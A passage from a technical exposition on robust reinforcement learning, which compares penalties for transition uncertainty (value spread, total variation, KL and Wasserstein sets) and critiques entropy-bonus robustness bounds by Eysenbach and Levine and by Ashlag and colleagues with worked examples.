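| Sum of absolute changes | half the gap between the highest and lowest values | 0 | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Euclidean length | standard deviation times $\sqrt S$ | 0 | 7.1 | 14.1 | 10 |
| Largest single change | sum of the distances from the median | 0 | 10 | 20 | 10 |

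The last two columns give the norm that appears in the penalty without the zero-sum requirement. The norm is at least as large for $(10,10)$, where nothing is at stake, as for $(10,0)$, where everything depends on which state comes next. (The paper calls the second spread a variance, and in places it uses the label $\kappa_1$ for the first, which its own definition calls $\kappa_\infty$.)

If each state-action pair has its own limits, the adversary lowers the worth of action $a$ by $\alpha_{s,a}+\gamma\beta_{s,a}\kappa_q(v)$, and the penalty is the average of this under the policy. If the actions in a state share one limit, the adversary first divides it among the actions. A share $b_a$ does harm $\gamma\,\pi(a\mid s)\,b_a\,\kappa_q(v)$, and the shares must have a $p$-norm of at most $\beta_s$. The most harmful division gives

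$$\big(\alpha_s+\gamma\beta_s\,\kappa_q(v)\big)\lVert\pi_s\rVert_q .$$

This is Derman and colleagues' penalty with the norm replaced by the spread. In their later paper, Derman and colleagues accept that the extra requirement makes policies less conservative, but say it takes more computation. By Kumar and colleagues' count, however, the increase is at most a logarithmic factor.

The formula reproduces the earlier results for the machine. Shifting 0.2 of probability changes one entry by −0.2 and another by 0.2, so the absolute changes sum to 0.4. The worst-case values of "run fast, repair when broken" were 4.5 and 2.0. Half the gap between them is 1.25, so the penalty is $0.5\times0.4\times1.25=0.25$. For the running machine, the formula gives $3+0.5\,(0.6\times4.5+0.4\times2.0)-0.25=4.5$, which matches the earlier value. Using the norm instead would give values of 3.6 and 1.1, and the loss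 for the running machine would be almost three times as large.

Both states of the machine lose exactly 0.5, which is the penalty times $1/(1-\gamma)$. Whenever every state-action pair has the same limit, the penalty is the same everywhere, so all values fall by the same amount, and neither their spread nor the ranking of the actions changes.

In general the limits differ, and the penalty must use the spread of the robust values, not the nominal ones. In the earlier example of an agent with a 0.01 chance of falling permanently into a worthless state, the penalty in the good state is $0.99\times0.01\times v$, which gives $v = 50.3$ as before. If the designer calculates the penalty once from the nominal value of 100, it is 0.99 per step, and the good state is worth only 1. This loss of 99 equals the general bound from the simulation lemma.

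If the reward depends on the next state, the spread of $r(s,a,s')+\gamma v(s')$ over the next states replaces $\gamma\kappa_q(v)$.

### Taking probability that is not there

Changes that sum to zero can still make a probability negative, so Kumar and colleagues require radii small enough that every kernel in the set is valid. Strictly, this again rules out any positive radius where some transition has zero nominal probability, but the formula can still be correct in such cases. In the machine example, repair has zero probability of failing under the nominal kernel, and the formula is correct because the worst change raises that probability. The formula is wrong when the worst change takes more probability from a state than the state has under the nominal kernel.

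The result can then be absurd. In the falling example, apply the same limit in the worthless state, which the agent never leaves. The formula lets the adversary move 0.01 of probability from the good state to the worthless one, although the chance of getting back to the good state is already zero. The two equations become

$$v_g=1+0.99\,v_g-0.0099\,(v_g-v_w),\qquad v_w=0.99\,v_w-0.0099\,(v_g-v_w),$$

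with the solution $v_g=1$ and $v_w=-99$, although no reward in the model is negative. The correct values are 50.3 and 0.

How soon this happens depends on the norm:

- With a limit on the sum of absolute changes, the adversary takes $\beta/2$ from the single best state, which must have at least that much nominal probability.
- With a Euclidean limit, it takes some probability from every state with an above-average value, so each of them must be a possible next state.
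- With a limit on the largest single change, it takes $\beta$ from every state above the median.

Kumar and colleagues timed their methods on random kernels with up to 100 states and a radius of 0.1. With 100 states and a limit on the largest single change, the formula subtracts 0.1 from the probability of each of the 50 highest-value states. This removes a total of 5 from a distribution that sums to 1, so some probabilities become negative. The timings do not depend on this, but the values computed in those runs are not the worst case over any set of valid kernels.

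For transitions that are physically impossible, such as a jump across a grid, they propose calculating the spread only over the states that the agent can reach from the current one. If the possible next states have values 10 and 8, half the gap is 1, whatever the other states are worth. Their formula for half the gap correctly leaves out the forbidden states, but their general definition sets the values of those states to zero, which would give 5 here. When actions share a limit, a next state is forbidden only if no action leads to it, so an action that never leads to a state can still be given a negative probability of reaching it if another action does lead there.

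Leaving these states out also removes any protection against them. In the falling example, the agent would keep its 100, as it does under a Kullback-Leibler limit.

### Total variation and contamination

Other uncertainty sets contain only valid probability distributions. Suppose an action can lead to three states worth 10, 6 and 0, with nominal probabilities 0.1, 0.9 and 0. The average value of the next state is then 6.4, and the nominal kernel never leads to the worst state.

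With a total variation limit of $e$, the adversary moves probability $e$ from the states that the action can reach, starting with the best, to the worst state in the model. With $e=0.2$, it takes all 0.1 from the first state and another 0.1 from the second, so the average falls by $0.1\times10+0.1\times6=1.6$, to 4.8. The spread formula would subtract $0.2\times(10-0)=2$, because it assumes that the best state has a probability of at least 0.2.

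The exact worst case also has a formula. Replace every value above some level $\eta$ with $\eta$. Moving a share $e$ of probability lowers the average of these capped values by at most $e(\eta-\min v)$, and the original values are at least as high as the capped ones. The best choice of $\eta$ makes the bound exact:

$$\min_{P}\ \mathbb{E}_{P}[v]=\max_{\eta\ge\min v}\ \Big(\mathbb{E}_{P_0}[\min(v,\eta)]-e\,(\eta-\min v)\Big).$$

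In the example, the best level is 6, which gives $6-0.2\times6=4.8$. If the best state's nominal probability is at least $e$, the best level is the highest value, and the formula reduces to the spread.

Wang and Zou used a simpler uncertainty set in 2021. The next state follows the nominal kernel with probability $1-R$, and the adversary chooses it freely with probability $R$. The worst average is $(1-R)\,\mathbb{E}_{P_0}[v]+R\min v$, so the penalty is $\gamma R\,(\mathbb{E}_{P_0}[v]-\min v)$. (Kumar and colleagues describe this set incorrectly, subtracting $R$ times the largest value instead of adding $R$ times the smallest.) With $R=0.2$, the average in the example is 5.12. The average falls less than under total variation with the same limit because the adversary must take probability from all next states in proportion, not just from the best. In the falling example, this set gives 50.3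 and 0 without special treatment of the worthless state, because the average there is already the minimum.

### Kullback-Leibler penalties

Instead of a hard limit, let the adversary pay $\lambda$ times the Kullback-Leibler divergence of its distribution $P$ from the nominal $P_0$. Define the distribution $P^*(s')=P_0(s')\,e^{-v(s')/\lambda}/Z$, where $Z=\mathbb{E}_{P_0}[e^{-v/\lambda}]$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Writing out the logarithms gives

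$$\mathbb{E}_P[v]+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\Vert\,P_0)=-\lambda\ln Z+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\Vert\,P^*).$$

The last term is zero at $P=P^*$ and positive otherwise. The worst case is therefore

$$-\lambda\ln\mathbb{E}_{P_0}\big[e^{-v/\lambda}\big],$$

and the adversary reaches it by making each next state more or less likely according to its value. When $\lambda$ is large compared with the differences in value, this is approximately $\mathbb{E}_{P_0}[v]-\mathrm{Var}_{P_0}(v)/(2\lambda)$. Unlike the Euclidean spread, which counts every state in the model equally, this variance weights each next state by its nominal probability.

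In the three-state example, the result is 6.34 with a weight of 10 and 6.10 with a weight of 1, including the adversary's penalty for changing the probabilities. It never drops below 6, however small the weight, because the adversary cannot assign any probability to the third state, whose nominal probability is zero.

The reversed divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(P_0\,\Vert\,P)$, is infinite if $P$ gives zero probability to an outcome that is possible under $P_0$, but it can be finite when $P$ adds new outcomes. An adversary limited by this divergence could make the third state reachable but could never make a nominal transition impossible.

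A hard limit $\mathrm{KL}(P\,\Vert\,P_0)\le\rho$ requires one more step, because the right weight is unknown:

$$\min_{\mathrm{KL}(P\Vert P_0)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_P[v]=\sup_{\lambda>0}\Big(-\lambda\ln\mathbb{E}_{P_0}\big[e^{-v/\lambda}\big]-\lambda\rho\Big).$$

For small $\rho$, the harm is about $\sqrt{2\rho}$ times the standard deviation of the next state's value. The best $\lambda$ generally differs between state-action pairs and changes with the value function, so a single fixed $\lambda$ does not correspond to a single fixed radius $\rho$.

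### Wasserstein sets

None of these measures depends on how similar two states are. The total variation distance is the same whether a robot's predicted position moves by a millimetre or across the room. The Wasserstein distance does depend on similarity, because it is the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other.

With a Wasserstein limit of $w$, the adversary looks for the steepest drop in value per unit of distance. Let $L$ be the steepest slope of the value function, meaning the largest difference in value between two states divided by the distance $d$ between them. The average value can then fall by at most $wL$. The exact worst case is

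$$\max_{\lambda\ge0}\ \Big(\mathbb{E}_{s\sim P_0}\Big[\min_{s'}\big(v(s')+\lambda\,d(s,s')\big)\Big]-\lambda w\Big),$$

and setting $\lambda=L$ recovers the simple bound.

Suppose the three states of the example lie on a line, one unit apart, with values 10, 6 and 0 in that order. The slope is 4 between the first two states, 6 between the last two, and 5 from the first to the last. With $w=0.2$, the adversary moves 0.2 of probability from the second state to the third, and the average falls by 1.2 to 5.2, which exactly matches the bound $wL$. If the action led to the first state with certainty, the steepest drop would start from a state the agent never reaches. The adversary could then lower the value by only 5 per unit of distance, so the average would fall by 1.0 and the bound of 1.2 would be too high.

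If all distinct states are at distance 1 from each other, the Wasserstein distance equals the total variation distance, and $L$ is the gap between the highest and lowest values. In continuous control problems, $L$ describes how smooth the value function is. A cliff edge, where a small displacement is disastrous, makes the penalty large even if the values vary little elsewhere. If the limit applies to the root mean square distance instead, the harm for small $w$ and a differentiable value function is about $w$ times the root mean square slope at the nominal next states. A steep place then matters only in proportion to how often the agent lands there.

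### Where the penalties are exact

Suppose a formula overstates the harm in some states, and the penalised equation has a solution $\hat v$. Applying the true robust Bellman operator to $\hat v$ subtracts no more than the formula did, so the result is at least $\hat v$. As with the reward penalties, applying the operator repeatedly never lowers the values, and they converge to the robust value function. So $\hat v$ is a lower bound on the robust value function in every state, even in the −99 case.

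| Penalty | Exact worst case over real kernels | Otherwise | Covers next states of zero nominal probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm of $v$ | only where the values are such that the worst change happens to sum to zero and leaves no probability negative | lower bound, if a solution exists | yes |
| Value spread | if the worst change takes no more probability from any state than it has | lower bound, if a solution exists | yes, unless the designer leaves them out |
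| Total variation with capped values | always | | yes |
| Contamination | always | | yes |
| KL penalty with weight $\lambda$ | always, if the adversary pays | with a hard limit $\rho$, subtracting $\lambda\rho$ gives a lower bound | no |
| Steepest slope times $w$ | if enough nominal probability lies at the top of the steepest drop | lower bound | yes, at a cost that grows with distance |

The last four rows assume a separate limit for each state-action pair. If the actions in a state share a limit, the penalty no longer splits into a norm of the policy and a spread of the values, because that requires the harm to grow in proportion to the share of the limit used on an action. For example, with a total variation limit, the first 0.1 of probability may come from a state worth 10 and the next 0.1 from one worth 6, so the second 0.1 does less harm. If the limit also couples different states,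 even an exact penalty for each state gives only a lower bound on the worst-case return.

A lower bound is still a guarantee, but the policy that maximises it need not have the best worst case. Suppose an agent with $\gamma=0.9$ chooses once between two actions. The first gives a reward of 1 and leads to a state worth 10, and the second gives a reward of 9.5 and leads to a state worth 0. The adversary may move 0.1 of the probability to a different state after either action. In the worst case, the first action is worth 9.1, but the second is still worth 9.5 because there is no worse state to move to. The spread formula subtracts 0.9 from both actions' values, giving 9.1 and 8.6, so the agent picks the first action and guarantees 0.4 less return than it could have.

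## How far entropy bonuses protect against changed dynamics

Entropy bonuses do not contain the value function, which appears in every exact penalty for transition uncertainty. Adding a bonus for policy entropy or state entropy is exactly equivalent to training against certain reward adversaries, and practitioners have long reported that agents trained with these bonuses also cope better with changed dynamics. Eysenbach and Levine tried to prove this for policy entropy with a lower bound on the return. Their published bound is false, but a corrected version holds.

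### Turning changed dynamics into changed rewards

Their setting has episodes of $T$ steps, no discounting and positive rewards. Let $P_0$ be the nominal kernel and $P$ the altered one. One can calculate the return under $P$ from runs under $P_0$ by weighting each run by how much more or less likely $P$ makes it. The logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms (Jensen's inequality). Applying this twice, once to the runs and once to the steps within a run, gives

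$$\ln R(\pi,P)\ \ge\ \ln T+\mathbb{E}_{P_0}\Big[\sum_t\tfrac1T\ln r(s_t,a_t)\Big]-\mathbb{E}_{P_0}\Big[\sum_t\ln\frac{P_0(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)}{P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)}\Big].$$

Everything on the right-hand side is an average under the nominal kernel. The altered kernel appears only in the last term, which has the same form as a cut in reward on each transition.

The uncertainty set limits these cuts in the way that the set for policy entropy limits cuts in reward. It contains every kernel $P$ with

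$$\mathbb{E}_{P_0}\Big[\sum_t\ln\sum_{a,s'}\frac{P_0(s'\mid s_t,a)}{P(s'\mid s_t,a)}\Big]\le\epsilon,$$

where the inner sum covers the transitions that are possible under $P_0$, and becomes an integral if states and actions are continuous. For any cuts $\Delta$ and any distribution $q$, the average cut under $q$ is at most $\ln\sum e^{\Delta}$ minus the entropy of $q$. Here $q$ is the joint distribution of the action and the next state, so its entropy is the policy's entropy plus the average entropy of the next state.

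The agent must therefore train on a different reward from the one that will judge it:

$$\bar r(s,a)=\tfrac1T\ln r(s,a)+H[s'\mid s,a].$$

Eysenbach and Levine call this reward pessimistic. The logarithm makes low rewards weigh more heavily, and the entropy term favours places where the nominal dynamics are already noisy. Write $J(\pi;P,r)$ for the expected total reward plus the policy's total entropy. Their Theorem 4.2 asserts that, for a suitable $\epsilon$,

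$$\min_P J(\pi;P,r)\ \ge\ \exp\big(J(\pi;P_0,\bar r)+\ln T\big).$$

### The missing budget

The inequality fails for an agent that receives a reward of 1 on each of two steps and chooses between two actions with equal probability under deterministic dynamics. The logarithm of the reward is 0 and the next state has no entropy, so $J(\pi;P_0,\bar r)$ equals the policy's entropy, $2\ln2$. The right side is $\exp(2\ln2+\ln2)=8$. The left side is about 3.39, because the agent collects a total reward of 2 under any kernel and its entropy adds $2\ln2$. The gap grows with episode length, and with ten steps the right side is 10,240 while the left is about 16.9.

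The error is in the second step of the proof in the paper's appendix. To remove the limit $\epsilon$, the proof makes the adversary pay for its changes, with the measure that defines the set as the price. A minimum under a limit is at least the minimum of the objective plus the price *minus* $\epsilon$, and the proof leaves out the subtraction. Restoring it gives a valid bound on the plain return for every $\epsilon$:

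$$\min_P R(\pi,P)\ \ge\ T\exp\big(J(\pi;P_0,\bar r)-\epsilon\big).$$

In the example, the nominal kernel has a measure of $\ln2$ per step, because the inner sum counts two actions with a ratio of 1 each. The set contains this kernel only if $\epsilon$ is at least $2\ln2$, and at that value the corrected bound is 2, which equals the agent's return. A corollary in the same paper has the plain return on the left-hand side of the inequality, and its adversary can also change the rewards. It has the same omission, so in the example it would imply that the agent's return of 2 is at least 8.

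Eysenbach and Levine worried that the set of transition kernels might be trivially small, and proved that $\epsilon$ is at least the policy's total entropy. They conclude that training with a larger entropy coefficient enlarges the set. But with deterministic dynamics and $|A|$ actions, every kernel has a measure of at least $\ln|A|$ per step, and a policy's entropy per step is at most $\ln|A|$. If $\epsilon$ equals the entropy, the set therefore contains only the nominal kernel when the policy is uniform and is empty otherwise. Brekelmans and colleagues found the same kind of fault in the set for changed rewards.

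### What the corrected bound covers

Suppose there are two actions, the dynamics are deterministic, and the adversary's budget is $\ln2+0.1$ per step. The adversary can make both actions slip (lead somewhere other than their nominal next state) with probability 0.095, or only one with probability 0.174. An agent that always takes the same action can therefore face a slip probability of 0.174, while one that chooses by a fair coin toss faces at most 0.095 on average. The entropy bonus helps here because the actions in a state share one budget, as they do in an s-rectangular set.

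The advantage disappears if each state-action pair has its own limit. The last term of the first inequality is the sum of the reversed Kullback-Leibler divergences, $\mathrm{KL}(P_0\Vert P)$, along the agent's path. If the designer limits that divergence to $\epsilon/T$ for each state-action pair, the first inequality alone gives a bound of $T\exp\big(\mathbb{E}_{P_0}[\sum_t\tfrac1T\ln r]-\epsilon\big)$. This bound contains no entropy, so this argument gives no reason to add a bonus for this set. The first limitation Eysenbach and Levine list is that they don't know how their robust set relates to the standard Kullback-Leibler sets or to those of classical robust control, and they allow that entropy-regularised agents may not be robust to them.

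The set can also leave out ordinary mistakes. In their worked example, states and actions lie between −10 and 10, and the next state is a linear function of both plus normal noise with a standard deviation of 1. The adversary shifts the mean by $\beta$ and raises the standard deviation to $\sqrt2$. When the predicted state is near the middle of the range, the measure per step is about $\beta^2/2+4.6$. (They print a constant of about 5.6, because of slips in the integral.) Other kernels compare as follows:

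| Kernel | Measure per step |
|---|---|
| Nominal | 6.0 |
| Wider noise, same mean | 4.6 |
| Wider noise, mean shifted by 1 | 5.1 |
| Same noise, mean shifted by 1 | 13.5 |

A limit of 5.2 allows a shifted mean with wider noise but not the nominal kernel. If the designer has misjudged only the mean, the limit would need to be 13.5, and subtracting that much at every step removes almost all of the guarantee.

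The guarantee also shrinks exponentially with episode length. Suppose an agent with a single action earns 1 per step, and the altered kernel gives it about a 1 per cent chance at each step of falling permanently into a nearly worthless state. This change uses 0.01 of the budget per step.

| Steps | Nominal return | Return under the altered kernel | Guaranteed return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 63.5 | 36.8 |
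| 1,000 | 1,000 | 100.5 | 0.05 |

In this example, the bound counts only the runs in which the agent never falls. It ignores the reward the agent collects before falling in the other runs.

The pessimistic reward also raises a practical problem, because its first term is divided by $T$ but the entropy bonus is not. If two actions give rewards of 10 and 1 and have the same effect on the state, an agent trained on $\bar r$ over 100 steps takes the better action only 50.6 per cent of the time. Someone who instead trains in the usual way on a reward $\rho$ gets a guarantee about a different reward, $e^{T\rho}$, apart from the next-state entropy. Over 100 steps, a difference of 0.1 in $\rho$ becomes a factor of about 22,000 in that reward. Eysenbach and Levine list the next-state entropy as their second limitation, because it is hard to estimate unless it is the same everywhere and can be ignored.

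### A bound based on where the agent spends its time

Ashlag and colleagues used the same two steps to derive a bound for state entropy. They compare visits instead of individual transitions. Let $d_0(s)$ and $d_P(s)$ be the shares of discounted time that the policy spends in state $s$ under the nominal and the altered kernel, and let $S$ be the number of states. Their uncertainty set contains every kernel with

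$$\tau\ln\Big(\frac1S\sum_s\Big(\frac{d_0(s)}{d_P(s)}\Big)^{1/\tau}\Big)\le\epsilon,$$

and their Theorem 3.3 bounds the average reward per step:

$$\min_P\ \mathbb{E}_P[r]\ \ge\ \exp\Big(\mathbb{E}_{P_0}[\ln r]-\tau\big(\ln S-H(d_0)\big)-\epsilon\Big).$$

This version subtracts both the budget $\epsilon$ and the normaliser $\tau\ln S$, and the set always contains the nominal kernel. It passes the two-step test because the reward per step is 1 and the right side can't exceed 1. If the world has two states and the agent spends one step in each, the bound is exactly 1 when the budget is zero. If the agent spends both steps in the same state, the bound at temperature 1 is 0.5, which is valid but loose.

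In the earlier example of an agent that earns 1 per step and may fall into a worthless state, with $\gamma=0.99$, the bound is exact. A 0.01 chance of falling reduces the share of discounted time in the good state from 1 to 0.503. At a temperature of 0.5, a budget of 0.34 is just large enough to include this kernel, and the right side of the bound is 0.503, or 50.3 in total. This precision requires the designer to state the budget in terms of visits. To check whether the set covers a particular change in the dynamics, the designer must work out how that change alters the visits under each policy.

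The bound can be far too low even when nothing changes. An agent that divides its time equally between a state with reward 100 and a state with reward 1 receives an average reward of 50.5 per step. With a budget of zero, the bound is 10, the geometric mean of the two rewards. If the agent ever visits a state with zero reward, the logarithm of that reward is minus infinity, so the bound is 0.

Ashlag and colleagues also show that adding policy entropy at the same temperature leaves the uncertainty set unchanged and lowers the bound by a factor that depends on how far the policy is from uniform. They call this a structural advantage of using state entropy alone. But this compares two lower bounds on the same quantity, and a weaker bound doesn't mean the policy is worse. They do not claim that either bound is tight, and they accept that policy entropy may help in practice.

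### Why an entropy bonus cannot equal a transition adversary

Could a better proof turn such a bound into an equality, as happened with rewards? Theorem 4.1 of Ashlag and colleagues rules this out for every regulariser that ignores the reward. Let $\Omega(\pi,P_0)$ be any term that depends only on the policy and the nominal kernel. Suppose that some set of kernels $\mathcal P$, which may itself depend on $\pi$ and $P_0$, satisfied

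$$\min_{P\in\mathcal P}\mathbb{E}_P[r]=\mathbb{E}_{P_0}[r]+\Omega(\pi,P_0)$$

for every reward function. Now let every reward equal $c$. The agent earns $c$ per step whatever the kernel, so the equation becomes $c=c+\Omega(\pi,P_0)$, and $\Omega(\pi,P_0)$ must be zero. The same argument applies to every policy and every nominal kernel, so $\Omega$ is zero everywhere.

Policy entropy, state entropy and any combination of them therefore fail the test, with or without a normaliser. The value-spread penalty passes because it is zero when all states have the same value.

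The theorem concerns equalities, so it does not affect the lower bounds. It also requires a single set of kernels to work for every reward function. For one task and one policy, a designer could still widen a set of kernels until the worst-case loss equaled a given penalty, provided the penalty did not exceed the largest loss that any kernel can cause.

The result also concerns returns, not the choice of policy. The example in its proof uses a constant reward, which makes every policy transition-robust, including the one with the highest entropy, so it does not show that an entropy bonus leads to a bad choice. The scale of the rewards, however, can affect that choice. Multiplying all rewards by 10 multiplies the return under every kernel by 10, so the transition-robust policy stays the same. But at a fixed temperature, the entropy bonus then counts for only a tenth as much relative to the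 reward, and the agent acts less randomly. So no fixed temperature can produce the transition-robust policy at every reward scale, except in problems where the temperature makes no difference to the best policy.

### Making the worst outcomes worse

An entropy bonus can make the optimal policy much riskier when two actions have similar average returns but very different risks. Ashlag and colleagues measure risk by the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average return over a chosen worst fraction of outcomes. (Their printed formula averages the best outcomes, but their proof uses the worst.) They state in Theorem 4.2 that for every temperature, every fraction and every number $M$, there is an MDP in which adding an entropy bonus lowers the CVaR of the optimal policy by $M$.

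Suppose one action gives a return of 10 for certain, and another gives 109.99 with probability 0.9 and −890 with probability 0.1, an average of 9.99. An agent without a bonus takes the certain 10. With a policy-entropy bonus at temperature 1, the difference of 0.01 has little effect on the agent's choice, so it gambles about half the time. The average of its worst 10 per cent of outcomes is then about −438, compared with 10 for the agent without a bonus. Making the bad outcome worse and the good one better, with the gamble's average held fixed, lowers that worst-case average without limit. A state-entropy bonus makes the agent gamble more than half the time, because the gamble can end in two different states, which increases state entropy.

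CVaR measures bad luck in a known model, whereas a transition adversary represents errors in the model. The entropy bonus does badly in the same example under both. If the true probability of the bad outcome is 0.2 instead of 0.1, the gamble has an expected return of −90. The agent with the bonus then has an expected return of about −40, while the agent without it still gets 10.

### Tests of policy entropy

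Eysenbach and Levine trained agents on simulated tasks and then changed the tasks. Most of the changes were fixed in advance or random, although they note that the robust objective corresponds to an adversary choosing the worst change.

| Test | Change | Choice of the change | Result with a high entropy coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a puck to a goal | New obstacle on the way | One fixed position | Often gets round it; the standard agent almost always collides |
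| Pressing a button | Button appears offset | Range of offsets | More robust than the standard agent |
| Navigating in two dimensions | New L-shaped obstacle | One fixed position | Often gets round it; the standard agent always collides |
| Pushing a puck | Puck displaced after 20 steps | Random direction, range of sizes | Only the largest coefficient copes with larger displacements |
| Walking and running robots | Different body mass | Range of masses | At least competitive with two purpose-built robust methods |
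| Inserting a peg | Hole moved | Search for the worst position | Still succeeds at 1.5 and 2 cm |
| Four control tasks | Altered reward | Worst case, by formula | Only agents with the bonus score well |
| Five-armed bandits | One of five reward functions | Worst case, exact | 0.91 of the best possible worst case |

Only the peg test included a search for the worst change in the environment. For each trained policy, the optimisation algorithm CMA-ES was used to find the most harmful hole position within a given distance. Both agents succeeded nearly every time when the hole moved only a little. At 1.5 and 2 cm, only the agent trained with an entropy bonus still solved the task, and beyond that neither did. Such a search may miss the worst position. Moving the hole also changes where the agent earns its reward of 100, so the test changes both the rewards and the dynamics. An episode lasts up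 to 200 steps and ends at the first success, so random movement near the hole gives the agent many attempts.

The bandit test is better evidence than the control tasks, which scored the agents with the bonus on their own training objective. For each of ten bandit problems, Eysenbach and Levine drew five random reward functions and searched for a training reward whose entropy set contained all five. The resulting policies reached on average 0.91 of the best possible worst-case reward, compared with 0.60 for choosing at random and 0.56 for planning with each arm's lowest reward. A linear program would have found the exact optimum, since the list of reward functions was finite.

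In the tests with changed masses, Eysenbach and Levine compared the entropy-regularised agents with two methods that Tessler, Efroni and Mannor published in 2019, which train the agent against a second player that interferes with its actions. Each result is an average over five random seeds, with 30 episodes per seed. The entropy-regularised agents used a newer learning algorithm, so Eysenbach and Levine also tested the older methods with larger networks, a second value estimate or more exploration. These changes made little difference, except that one of the older methods performed best on the one-legged Hopper at high mass when it had a larger network. The entropy-regularised agents needed a large entropy coefficient to do well.

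In the puck test with the new obstacle, both agents ran for 100 episodes from the same starting position. They used the same code and differed only in the entropy coefficient (0.01 against 0.00001), so the test isolates the effect of the bonus well. The button test is less relevant to dynamics than it looks, because the experimenters shifted the button's position in the agent's observations and did not change the physics.

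The navigation test also shows that the bonus does more than add noise. The agent trained with the bonus acted almost deterministically while passing costly regions and more randomly afterwards. A standard agent with the same amount of noise added everywhere also got around the new obstacle, but it entered the costly regions.

Even the corrected theorem does not explain the obstacle results. These simulators are deterministic, so an obstacle gives zero probability to a next state that was certain before. The ratio $P_0/P$ is then infinite, and no finite budget admits the change. The agent does better in these tests because it spreads its runs over several routes. If it divides them equally among four separate routes and an obstacle blocks one, three quarters of the runs still succeed, whereas an agent with a single route may lose all of them.

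### Tests of state entropy

An agent that randomises each action does not necessarily vary its route. In the earlier fork example, a wall across the left branch would stop the agent with a policy-entropy bonus almost every time, and the agent with a state-entropy bonus about three times in four.

Ashlag and colleagues looked for this difference in larger tasks. They trained agents with no bonus, with a policy entropy bonus, and with a state entropy bonus plus some policy entropy. For each type of bonus, they used the largest coefficient that reduced performance on the unchanged task by less than 5 per cent. They tested each agent over 200 episodes, with 25 random seeds per method.

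The first task was an empty eight-by-eight grid called MiniGrid. The agent starts in the top left corner and earns a reward of 1 for reaching the bottom right. The changes at test time were:

- **A long wall**, six cells high, in a randomly chosen column. The agents with state entropy did much better than the other two groups.
- **Seven blocked cells**, scattered at random. Both bonuses helped, and policy entropy had a slight advantage.
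- **A goal moved to a random cell.** Policy entropy helped, and adding state entropy helped more.

They then repeated the puck-pushing task with a wall of three blocks between the puck and the goal, and counted a run as a success if the puck ended within 0.1 of the goal. State entropy again gave substantially more successes than policy entropy. Eysenbach and Levine had found that policy entropy alone often got the puck round an obstacle of the same size. The two results are hard to compare because the position of the blocks differed by about 20 cm between the studies, the learning algorithms differed, and only the later study capped the loss on the unchanged task.

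None of these changes was a worst case, since the experimenters fixed the position of the wall in the puck task and drew the changes to the grid at random. The results also don't test Theorem 3.3. A blocked cell gets no visits, so if the agent used to visit it, the ratio $d_0/d_P$ is infinite and the change lies outside the set at any budget. The grid also gives no reward before the agent reaches the goal, which makes the bound zero. The moved goal is closer to the theory of reward-robustness, though a random new position is much easier to handle than one chosen by an adversary.

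Because the state-entropy agents also had a policy-entropy bonus, Ashlag and colleagues checked which bonus was responsible for their performance with the wall. Training with state entropy alone was unstable, so they first trained an agent with both bonuses, then continued for another two million steps with only the state-entropy bonus. The agent's policy entropy dropped considerably, but its performance with the wall stayed about the same.

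Raising the temperature of the state-entropy bonus improved success with the wall at first, but the gains then levelled off. The set of transition kernels in Theorem 3.3 also grows with the temperature, but it doesn't include a kernel with a wall across visited cells at any temperature.

The benefit also depended on how many rollouts (complete runs of the policy) went into each estimate of the state entropy. Ashlag and colleagues divided a fixed total of 32 rollouts per update into groups, estimated the entropy separately in each group, and tuned the temperature for each group size they tried. With small groups, state entropy could do worse than policy entropy, and with groups of four the difference between them was no longer clear. Performance on the unchanged task hardly varied, so testing only that task would not reveal the problem.

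One of their two explanations is that agents learn the wrong behaviour from small groups. An agent visits the widest variety of states in a single run by taking the longest route to the goal, so it learns to take that same route every time. In a two-by-six grid, it would zigzag through every cell it could instead of choosing randomly among short routes. It would score well on the estimated entropy but have no alternative route if somebody blocked its path.

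The other explanation is statistical error. With $n$ runs, the error of their state entropy estimate shrinks like $n^{-1/D}$, where $D$ is the number of state dimensions, while errors in the return or the policy entropy shrink like $n^{-1/2}$. Halving the error takes four times as many runs for the return, and about a thousand times as many for state entropy in ten dimensions. But in the puck task, where they measured the effect, they calculated the entropy from the puck's two coordinates alone. The two rates are the same when $D=2$, so the preference for long fixed routes is the more likely cause there.

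## The policies each adversary produces

A penalty lowers the agent's expected return, but it changes the agent's policy only if it lowers the return from some actions more than others. Two adversaries that reduce the expected return by about the same amount can therefore lead to opposite policies.

### A bridge and a road

An agent chooses between two paths. A bridge leads to a state worth 10 with probability 0.95, and otherwise the agent falls into a state worth 0. A road always leads to a state worth 9. These values include discounting. The nominal agent takes the bridge, which is worth 9.5 on average.

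The table gives the score of each path if the agent always takes it, and then the best policy.

| Adversary or penalty | Bridge | Road | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5 | 9 | bridge |
| Cuts each action's reward by up to 0.3 | 9.2 | 8.7 | bridge |
| Moves the two rewards a Euclidean distance of up to 1 | 8.5 | 8 | bridge 69% of the time |
| Entropy bonus at temperature 1, with the constant $\ln 2$ subtracted | 8.8 | 8.3 | bridge 62% of the time |
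| Pays 5 times the KL divergence to change the transitions | 8.6 | 9 | road |
| Moves up to 0.1 of probability, and either path can end in a fall | 8.5 | 8.1 | bridge |
| Moves up to 0.1 of probability, but only the bridge can end in a fall | 8.5 | 9 | road |

Equal cuts leave the gap of 0.5 between the paths unchanged. The Euclidean limit of 1 is larger than that gap, so mixing the paths raises the agent's guarantee from 8.5 to 8.59.

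The KL adversary multiplies the probability of each outcome by $e^{-v/5}$ and rescales, which raises the chance of a fall from 5 to 28 per cent. This lowers the bridge's average value to 7.2, and adding the divergence penalty of 1.4 gives the bridge a score of 8.6. The adversary cannot change the result of taking the road, because the nominal kernel gives the road only one outcome. The agent takes the road whenever the weight on the divergence is below about 7.3.

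The last two rows have the same total variation limit but give opposite answers, because they differ in whether the designer thinks the road could also fail. If both routes could fail, the adversary lowers the value of the bridge by 1.0 and that of the road by 0.9, a difference too small to change which route is better. If only the bridge could fail, the road keeps its full value and the preferred route changes.

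### When the nominal policy stays optimal

Suppose every state-action pair has the same limits. The adversary may cut the reward by at most $\alpha$ and change the transition probabilities by a vector of $p$-norm at most $\beta$ whose entries sum to zero. Suppose also that all these balls lie inside the probability simplex, the set of valid probability distributions, so that no change makes a probability negative. With the value-spread penalty of Kumar and colleagues, the robust Bellman equation is

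$$v(s)=\max_a\Big[r_0(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P_0(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')\Big]-\alpha-\gamma\beta\,\kappa_q(v).$$

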